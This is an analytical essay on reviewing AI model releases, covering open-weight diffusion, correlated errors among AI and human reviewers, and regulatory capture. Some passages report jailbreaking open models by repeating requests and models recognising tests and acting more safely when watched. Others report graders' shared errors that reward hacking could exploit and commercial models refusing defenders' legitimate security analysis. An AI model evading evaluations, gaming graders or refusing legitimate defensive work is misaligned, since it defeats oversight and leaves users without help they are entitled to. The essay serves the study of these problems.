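The number of actors who could release a given capability grows quickly. The data in *Open-weight models*, a running series by the research group Epoch AI, give a rough count. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's general index of ability in August 2025. Google passed that score in November and Anthropic in February 2026. By 20 April, Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had passed it too, and Moonshot, a Beijing company, had published its model's weights.

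That makes at least six developers in under nine months, though the scores have margins of error of several points and the exact order is uncertain. In the model above, going from one actor to six raises the chance of a release worth −1 from 16% to 65%. The number of developers may keep growing, as The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported that three big Chinese companies from other parts of the tech industry had started building their own language models.

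A lead over the nearest closed rival can be very short. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the AI Security Institute had ever seen, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its customers later that month. Anthropic's caution therefore kept hacking ability of this kind from wider release for a few weeks at most.

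The lead over open-weight models is longer, and four estimates from 2026 put it at between three and seven months.

| Who measured it | When | What they compared | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

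In the latest comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. For Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the gap was 177 days. A reviewer who could stop every American company from publishing weights would have delayed open access to Ergo's level of ability very little, because a more capable Chinese model was already available.

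The true lag may be longer than these figures. Raschka compared only public models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Holding a model back might lengthen the lag further, since one way to catch up is to train a new model on a leading model's answers, which are harder to get if outsiders can't use that model.

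### Why one open release undoes everyone else's restraint

If five companies keep a capability behind an API and a sixth publishes the weights of a model that has it, any customer the five block can switch to the open model. AISI had little trouble getting past the safeguards on recent open models. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, the testers got it to comply by repeating the request a few times. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed models in the comparison.

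The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar comparison by the non-profit SaferAI. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. Anthropic's restraint protects people only from would-be attackers who have no other model to use.

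Hardware costs still keep some people out. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its Kimi K3 model. That may be a serious obstacle for a criminal gang, but it won't be for a foreign intelligence service.

Commey asks who is delayed when a developer withholds a model. As an illustration, well-funded attackers might need 1.05 years on average to get a substitute, by stealing one, building one or waiting for a foreign release, while ordinary defenders might need 1.43 years. Nobody has measured the real values. With these numbers, 61% of the attackers would have a substitute after a year of withholding, but only 50% of the defenders would. Publishing the weights at that point would add more to the defenders' abilities than to the attackers'.

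Release would also help amateur attackers, who have few other options, and this can outweigh the gain to defenders. Commey does not claim that release is better overall. But withholding could hurt defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the data contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

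Countries also disagree about what a release is worth. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, presents open weights as a way to give poorer countries advanced and affordable AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models could enable serious misuse if their weights were open and that others could concentrate power if they were closed. A government that approves a release for such reasons may have made no error and may just value the benefits more than others do, in which case sharing evidence or raising the bar for release will not settle the disagreement. Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone defers to national law, the curse recurs between countries, and the country most in favour of release decides for the rest.

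Open developers show some signs of restraint. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model scored 81% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the precautions, though it was still better at hacking than the model before it. Moonshot said that it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a mild form of conformity, since the company aims to publish only what someone else can already do. But each advance by a closed developer may then raise the limit on what Moonshot will publish.

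### What a reviewer with national reach can do

A central reviewer removes the unilateralist's curse among the developers it controls, because one judgement replaces many, but it has no effect on other developers. Suppose ten developers hold a capability whose release is worth −1, five of them in a country with a central reviewer and five elsewhere. Without any review, the chance of a release is 82%. If the reviewer is as fallible as any one developer, the chance falls to 65%. Even a reviewer that never makes a mistake lowers it only to 58%, because the five developers abroad still decide for themselves.

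Export controls don't close this gap. As Commey observes, American limits on chip sales may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Chinese rules on AI services don't let Beijing recall copies held abroad either. Closing the gap would take an agreement between governments. Their interests overlap in places, and in October 2026 China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware.

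A foreign release can also lower the stakes of the reviewer's own decision. If a similar model will be freely available in six months, refusing a dangerous model prevents only about six months of harm, and refusing a safe one forgoes only about six months of benefits. Both kinds of mistake do less damage, so the reviewer has no clear reason to become stricter or more lenient. The stakes do not fall, however, if six months is long enough for an irreversible disaster or for defenders to prepare.

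AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before others can exploit them. Whether they manage it depends on how fast they work. If defenders need six months on average to put protection in place, and well-funded attackers need Commey's 1.05 years to find a substitute, a six-month head start protects a typical defender in time in only 52% of cases. Doubling the head start to a year raises this to 64%.

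Security fixes can be slow to reach users even after developers publish them. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had already published the fixes, but users had not yet received the update.

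## Why many reviewers can count as few

Reviewers often miss the same dangers, so a panel of five may catch no more than two reviewers who make mistakes independently. The panel figures so far were calculated as if all reviewers' mistakes were independent, meaning that a danger one reviewer misses is no harder for the next to spot.

### What makes a crowd wise

In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton analysed a contest at a country fair to guess the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the true weight, and closer than any individual guess. According to *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, this happens when people's errors are independent and spread evenly around the truth, because the high guesses cancel the low ones. A crowd therefore needs members who know different things and err in different directions, and a sensible way to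 combine their guesses.

Sharing opinions can undermine the wisdom of crowds. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each group six factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. Each student sat alone, answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, the students learned nothing about the others' answers on two questions, saw the group's average on two more, and saw everyone's answers on the other two.

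The first guesses were collectively good only when combined in the right way. Switzerland had 184 people per square kilometre, but the plain average of the guesses was 2,644 because a few were enormous. The geometric mean, which gives huge guesses less weight, was 132. Across all the questions, the geometric mean was closer to the truth than an individual's guess 77% of the time.

When students could see other people's answers, their guesses moved closer together, but the group's combined answer did not become significantly more accurate. A group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the spread of their guesses. Since the spread shrank and the group's error barely changed, the typical student's guess became more accurate. The students also became more confident, so anyone relying on the group for advice would have seen a confident consensus that was hardly more accurate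 than the combined answer from their earlier, more varied guesses.

Sharing estimates sometimes helps a group. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Groups were more likely to improve after sharing when a few of the first guesses were far too high than when the guesses were evenly spread. A review panel can get some of the benefits of both independent judgment and discussion by collecting written verdicts first and discussing them afterwards, as many breast screening programmes do.

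### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Error correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly reviewers tend to be wrong on the same cases. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. A panel of n reviewers is then worth this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling. Neighbours often give similar answers, so interviewing a whole street reveals less than interviewing the same number of strangers. As the number of reviewers n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) point out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* that at a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most two independent reviewers.

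If each of two reviewers misses a share p of dangerous models, the chance that both miss the same one is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of dangers and their errors are independent, both miss the same 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.44, both miss 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5%. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Adding the second reviewer therefore halves the number of missed dangers instead of cutting it by 90%.

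| Error correlation | Two reviewers are worth | Five reviewers are worth | Upper limit | Both of two miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | none | 1% |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5 | 2.8% |
| 0.44 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 5.0% |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 8.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |

The reason reviewers make the same mistakes also matters. Ghanem and Al-Bander use an engineering model of backup systems, in which some failures have a common cause and the rest are independent. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of dangerous models, and 4 of those 10 percentage points come from a fault common to every reviewer, such as a standard test that cannot detect a certain danger. Two reviewers will then both miss 4.4% of dangerous models. Whether there are five reviewers or a hundred, all of them will miss 4.0%.

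This changes the results for the five-reviewer panel considerably.

| Approvals needed | Dangerous models approved, independent errors | Dangerous models approved, shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 30% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 7.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 4.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 4.0% |

When reviewers share a fault, requiring a fourth or fifth approval prevents hardly any false approvals. If their wrongful refusals are still independent, the extra requirement blocks as many safe models as it would without the shared fault. When a false approval is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, the shared fault lowers the best rule from four approvals to three and raises the expected loss under the best rule from 273 to about 2,160.

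A sixth reviewer who is no more accurate than the others but doesn't share their fault would help far more. If all six had to approve, the panel would pass 0.4% of dangerous models instead of 4.0%.

The correlation between pairs of reviewers does not determine how often a whole panel will fail. In the shared-fault example, the correlation between any two reviewers is 0.375. The same figure could arise because dangers vary smoothly in how hard they are to spot. If that difficulty follows a beta distribution, a standard choice, only 1.3% of dangerous models would get past all five reviewers, about a third as many as in the shared-fault example.

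Reviewers with nothing in common can still fail on the same hard cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment in which the software engineers Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program, each written separately to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

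AI models now grade many of the tests that other models take, so their shared errors matter for release review. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used existing answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the one with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies.

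In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five bands by ability and compared models from different developers within each band. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

In another experiment, nine models graded answers from 39 others without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One grader, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a much larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test.

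*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors affect a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The study counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

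Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looked. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while about 0.02% would be expected if their errors were independent. On two other sets of sentences, the best single judge beat the panel, once by 6.5 points. In a fourth test, which asked the judges to pick the better of two AI responses, the correlation was 0.44.

These tasks were easier and narrower than deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon, where the correlation could be higher or lower. Most of the models are also old, but in November 2026 Gorbett, Shaham and Jana reported similar problems for 15 open-weight models judging whether claims were true, in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Depending on the dataset, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

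### How often human committees agree

Human reviewers, by contrast, often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees without letting either see the other's reviews. In 2014 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Committees deciding at random at the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on 35% of papers. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

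The committees' disagreement was embarrassing for the conference, but it also means that the second committee added information. Their average scores in 2021 correlated at 0.59. Part of that correlation reflects the papers' real quality, which both committees should notice, so their errors were probably less correlated.

The results for ethical problems are closer to release review, because those reviewers were looking for possible harm. In 2021, one committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Using two committees almost doubled the number of flagged papers, to 42. The small overlap also suggests that each committee missed many papers that deserved a flag, or flagged many that didn't. There was no correct list to compare them with, so nobody knows which.

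Greater agreement would not necessarily have been better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by counting each paper's references, yet both would choose badly. For papers accepted in 2014, they found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and the number of citations seven years later. Scores for rejected papers did correlate with citations, so the reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones.

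### What testers of AI models have in common

Government testers, outside institutes and developers are separate organisations, but they may share tests, evidence and tools. They also test the same model, which may behave differently when it detects a test.

#### The same benchmarks

Developers and outside testers often use the same public tests. If a model has learned the answers to a test, or the test measures the wrong thing, everyone who uses it makes the same error. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks mentioned earlier, open-weight models seemed closer to the best closed models on tests with public questions than on tests with private ones. Ten reviewers using only the public tests would probably all have overrated the open models.

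Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an error common to all judges cannot be detected from the judges' scores alone. If five reviewers rate a model's safety at 7 out of 10, the correct rating may be 7, or it may be 4 and all five overrated the model by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires an outside reference, such as a test with known answers or a record of what happened after release.

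#### The same access and documents

Outside testers usually depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model and for information about how it was trained and deployed. If the developer gives them all an incomplete log or a version of the model that differs from the one it releases, they will all be misled in the same way.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading evidence by who could have altered it. An AI system's own account of what it did gets the lowest grade, and logs that the provider controls come next. Records that outside witnesses have sealed against later changes rank higher, and records made inside secure hardware that prevents tampering from the start rank higher still. They calculate that a company's own audit team, helped by a second AI system and the provider's logs, would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. But that figure rests on assumptions, including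 that 90% of the second system's misses share a cause with the first's.

Authentic records can mislead too. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a survey of 3,413 web addresses that excluded 82 because the software may have read only part of their responses. A secure signature on one of those readings would have proved that nobody had altered it, but not that it was complete.

#### AI graders from the same families

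Two testers who write their own questions may still use the same model, or two closely related ones, to mark the answers. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges, which together were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one outperformed every individual judge.

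AI graders can also agree with one another while disagreeing with people. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI systems review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. The human reviewers could have been wrong, although their scores better predicted which papers the conference accepted.

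Baumann and colleagues then had an AI model rewrite the papers without adding new science, and the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points. In safety testing, a developer who trains a model to satisfy AI graders may similarly teach it to exploit errors the graders share. Averaging the scores of many graders would not fix this, because it removes only the errors that differ between them.

#### Models that recognise tests

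A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could fool every tester at once, even if its developer did not intend this. Choosing more independent testers will not help if they all run tests the model can recognise.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to classify records of conversations and tasks as tests or real use. Given one record of each kind, they would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In every closed-model family, newer releases did better than older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model frequently said it was being tested.

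Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, some of which involved controlling a simulated robot. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But models sometimes went ahead anyway. One noted that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, decided that it was probably expected to pour a liquid, and poured it.

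These comparisons can't show that suspicion caused the safer behaviour, since the more obviously dangerous tasks may also look more like tests. Other researchers have tried adding thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one group found that this changed how often models acted covertly, while another found at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so a tester who searches the written reasoning could miss that they had recognised it.

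If recognising a test does affect a model's behaviour, testers need evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model. They could examine its behaviour in real use, though for a first release that evidence has to come from internal use or a small group of customers. They could also study its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues, who altered this activity in a model to weaken its recognition of tests and found that its answers became more like those it gives in ordinary use.

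### When shared errors help

Correlated errors make a panel's members less likely to catch each other's mistakes. But when any one of several developers can release a model alone, correlated errors make a bad release less likely, because the developers' mistakes overlap more often. If two developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a model, the chance that at least one does so is 19% if their errors are independent and 15% if their errors have a correlation of 0.44.

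The same thing happens in the model of the unilateralist's curse. Five independent actors had a 58% chance of releasing something worth −1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance falls to about 41%, because there are fewer independent chances for someone to be far too optimistic. A release worth +1 still happens more than 98% of the time. The actors also need a smaller correction. Each has to require an estimate above about 0.67, instead of 0.83, to bring the risk back to that of a single actor.

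AI developers who use the same benchmarks and graders may therefore suffer less from the curse than the same number of independent developers would. But their mistakes are more likely to coincide, so several may release the same dangerous capability at once.

Shared errors can make a strict panel less obstructive too. If five reviewers must all approve a release and each wrongly refuses 20% of safe models, together they block 67% of safe models when their errors are independent. They block 54% if 8 of those 20 percentage points come from false alarms that all five share. Ideally, reviewers who can each block a release would miss different dangers but raise the same false alarms, which is hard to arrange.

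### Which kinds of diversity worked

Several obvious ways to make AI reviewers more independent have failed when researchers measured them.

| Change | Who measured it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instructions, reversed answer order or more random answers | Kohli | Nine judges still worth about 2.2 votes |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Kohli | Worth fell to 1.9 votes |
| Only the best judge from each family | Kohli | Seven judges worth 1.9 votes |
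| Judges from different families | *SynthAVE* | Correlation of 0.34 instead of 0.53 |
| Pairs from different families | Gorbett and colleagues | Correlation of 0.26 instead of 0.36 |

Using models from different companies usually lowers the correlation somewhat. But in Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped either. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation to 0.20 would make nine judges worth 3.5 independent votes, but none of the changes Kohli tried came close to this.

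Reducing the correlation between reviewers may also prevent few mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a slightly different method, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The overlap depends partly on correlation and partly on how often each reviewer is wrong.

Better reviewers helped more. Gorbett and colleagues also judged claims with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a model's internal activity. Two probes jointly accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' ordinary answers. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors, so the improvement came almost entirely from greater accuracy. For release review, this favours funding better tests before adding another organisation to run the existing ones.

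Checking for contradictions can expose some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. But the check misses many errors, because both models can accept the false statement and reject the true one.

Tests based on an outside standard can catch bugs that a varied panel of reviewers misses. In a small experiment, Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in five short programs and had four models from three families review each program five times. All four missed a violation of a medical coding rule every time. Tests written from the rules caught all five bugs, although this is weak evidence because Zietsman knew where the bugs were when writing the tests.

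Human reviewers also appear to be more independent than AI ones. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate comes from drawing answers at random from a pool of 100 people, not from observing real panels, so it could miss errors that particular groups share. Ten biologists who trained in the same laboratory, for example, might be worth fewer independent votes.

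## How reviewers are captured, one at a time or by choice among many

The error rates used so far are for reviewers who want to get the answer right. A reviewer is captured when it starts to serve the company it reviews, or those with political power over it, instead of the public. This can happen without a bribe, and the reviewer may not notice the change.

### How a company wins over its reviewer

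The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and get it designed for their own benefit, because a few companies share the gains while the losses are spread across many customers. A rule that raises prices slightly may cost each customer a few dollars a year, too little to make it worth learning about the rule. It may be worth millions to each of a handful of companies, so they hire lobbyists and fund campaigns. Officials then hear mostly from the companies, and politicians who support them get votes and money in return. Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start up since the board's creation in 1938.

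Captured release review could keep competitors out. A large AI developer might welcome an expensive review that its smaller rivals can't afford. Capture can therefore lead reviewers to wrongly refuse rivals' models as well as wrongly approve the developer's own.

A developer can influence a tester because it supplies things the tester needs. Where no law guarantees access to an unreleased model, the developer can give less access to a tester who embarrassed it last time. After months of relying on the developer to explain the model, the tester may also come to see the risks much as the developer does. A private tester may depend on developers' fees. A public tester can rarely match developers' salaries, so its staff may hope to work for the companies they are reviewing.

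The US patent office provides good evidence of capture through hiring. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Examiners were also more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them. Later patents cited the extra patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality.

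But future jobs can also make officials stricter. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the American financial regulator. Those who left for private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, which is consistent with trying to show employers their skill. Law firms hire lawyers for their skill in court, whereas a patent examiner's leniency directly benefits the future employer. An AI tester who hopes to join a developer could face either incentive, depending on whether the developer values rigorous or agreeable testers.

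### Pressure from above

A government reviewer that takes nothing from industry can still be captured by politicians. Whoever appoints its director, sets its budget and controls what it publishes can push it to approve too much or too little. In 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was ready to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled it, the first time a health secretary had publicly done so. A federal judge later called the decision politically motivated and ordered the FDA to lift the restriction.

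A government that wants to stay ahead of a foreign rival may press an AI reviewer for approvals, and a government in a dispute with a particular company may press for refusals. Better tests would not solve the problem, because the reviewer's technical staff could be excellent in both cases.

### Why splitting the job can help

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argue for dividing a regulator's powers in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999). In their model, a regulator learns things about a firm that the government can't observe, and may hide them in return for a share of the firm's profit. To prevent this, the government has to reward disclosure by at least as much as the firm would pay for silence. If the government splits the job between two regulators, each knows only part of the truth and can't be sure what the other has found. This makes corrupt deals harder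 to arrange, so the government can deter them with smaller rewards. If regulators are honest, splitting the job brings no such benefit.

Adding a second reviewer makes corruption more expensive for the developer. Suppose that hiding a dangerous flaw is worth $100 million to a developer. If one reviewer knows about the flaw, the government must offer a bonus of more than $100 million for exposing it, since the developer could match anything less to keep the reviewer quiet. If two reviewers know, and either can collect the bonus alone, the developer has to match it twice, so a bonus of just over $50 million is enough. Few governments pay such bonuses, but a reviewer's reputation for catching what others missed could have a similar effect.

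The argument fails if the two reviewers can agree with each other to stay silent in exchange for payment, or if both answer to the same person. The next table shows how much this matters for the five-reviewer panel, where an honest reviewer passes 10% of dangerous models and a captured reviewer passes all of them.

| Risk of capture | One reviewer | 3 of 5 must approve | 5 of 5 must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
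| None | 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 10% for each reviewer, independently | 19% | 5.1% | 0.02% |
| 10% for all of them at once | 19% | 10.8% | 10.0% |

A panel gives good protection against a company that has to win over its reviewers one at a time, but much less against a president or minister who can replace the director of every agency on it. Five agencies in one government may therefore add less protection than two reviewers who depend on different people for their jobs and money.

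The voting rule also determines who can capture the review most easily. If all five reviewers must approve a release, a developer may have to capture every one of them to release an obviously dangerous model, but a politician can block a safe model by capturing a single reviewer. If three approvals are enough, either would need to capture three reviewers, assuming the others judge correctly.

### When the developer chooses its reviewer

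Having many reviewers is no protection if the developer needs approval from only one and can choose which. The developer can then go auditor shopping, which means choosing the reviewer most likely to approve. If it can approach five reviewers in turn and stop at the first approval, it will get a dangerous model through 41% of the time, the same rate as under the one-of-five rule.

Competition can also lower each reviewer's standards, because a strict reviewer loses clients to lenient ones and must relax or go out of business. If competition led each of five reviewers to pass 20% of dangerous models instead of 10%, a developer who tried all five would get approval for 67% of them.

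Several markets have worked roughly like this. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied New York State garages that test car emissions in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and drivers whose cars failed were more likely to go elsewhere next time. Becker and Milbourn studied the agencies that companies pay to rate their debt in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). As a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less well.

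Defenders of such markets usually point to reputation. A certificate from a firm known to pass everyone is worth little, so clients should want a strict auditor. This works best when customers can tell good audits from bad ones and care about the difference. Drivers getting their cars tested mostly want the certificate. Buyers of AI services may care more, but the people most at risk from a pandemic or a large cyberattack may not be customers.

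### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix reviewer capture comes from an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat and described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to send the state regulator a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

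The audits were largely worthless. Auditors risked losing a client if they reported the truth, so they tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the true figure. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 of the plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

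- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements at the same plants, which the study calls back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched the back-checks.

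Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with a pollution limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. This is strong evidence that the false reports came from auditors' incentives and not from a lack of skill or equipment.

In response, the plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, and the largest cuts came from the worst polluters. The regulator tended to reserve its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to lose from an honest report.

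The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. An auditor assigned at random might still skip the measurements if nobody checked, and back-checks might do little if plants could fire any auditor whose readings passed them. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, while two AI testers may reasonably disagree about what to measure.

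Increasing inspections alone had much less effect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a separate experiment in Gujarat, in which the same researchers helped the regulator roughly double its inspections of some plants. Emissions hardly changed, partly because the regulator's staff had already been targeting the plants they suspected most.

### Competing certifiers and a single regulator for medical devices

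Medical devices are a closer comparison to release review, because Europe and the US have long reviewed similar products in different ways. In Europe, the maker of a higher-risk device chooses and pays one of several dozen notified bodies, mostly private organisations that national governments authorise to certify devices. One approval lets the maker sell the device throughout the European market. In the US, the FDA decides for the whole country. Manufacturers pay it fees too, but they can't apply to a rival agency if it refuses.

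In *Comparison of rates of safety issues* (2016), Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues followed 309 devices for the heart, joints and nervous system that entered the European market between 2005 and 2010. Of the devices approved first in Europe, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the US. After adjustment for differences between the devices, the rate was 2.9 times as high for those approved first in Europe, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 6.2.

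The comparison doesn't show that competition between certifiers caused the difference. Manufacturers choose where to launch and may have taken their less proven devices to Europe first. The legal standards also differed. The FDA demanded evidence that a high-risk device helps patients, while European certifiers asked mainly whether it was safe and performed as the maker intended. A single European agency applying the same standard might have approved many of the same devices.

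*How a Fake Hip Showed Up Failings in European Device Regulation* (Cohen, 2012) gives more direct evidence of leniency. Journalists posed as a company seeking approval for a metal hip implant whose design was based on one already recalled for safety reasons, and some notified bodies were willing to help bring the implant to market. A few lenient certifiers are enough to undermine such a system, even if most are careful.

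The scandal over breast implants made by the French company PIP shows a different weakness. PIP secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone while its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, kept approving its quality controls. The certifier announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. The fraud was PIP's, and it doesn't prove that the certifier wanted to be lenient. But a certifier paid by the company it inspects has little reason to turn up without warning, and in 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the law then in force imposed no general duty to make unannounced visits.

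The main complaint about the American system is delay. In a 2010 survey by Makower and colleagues, partly funded by the device industry, companies reported that their products reached American patients about two years later than European ones. Patients who would have benefited lost those two years, but a survey of frustrated manufacturers is probably a poor source on the patients whom the delay protected.

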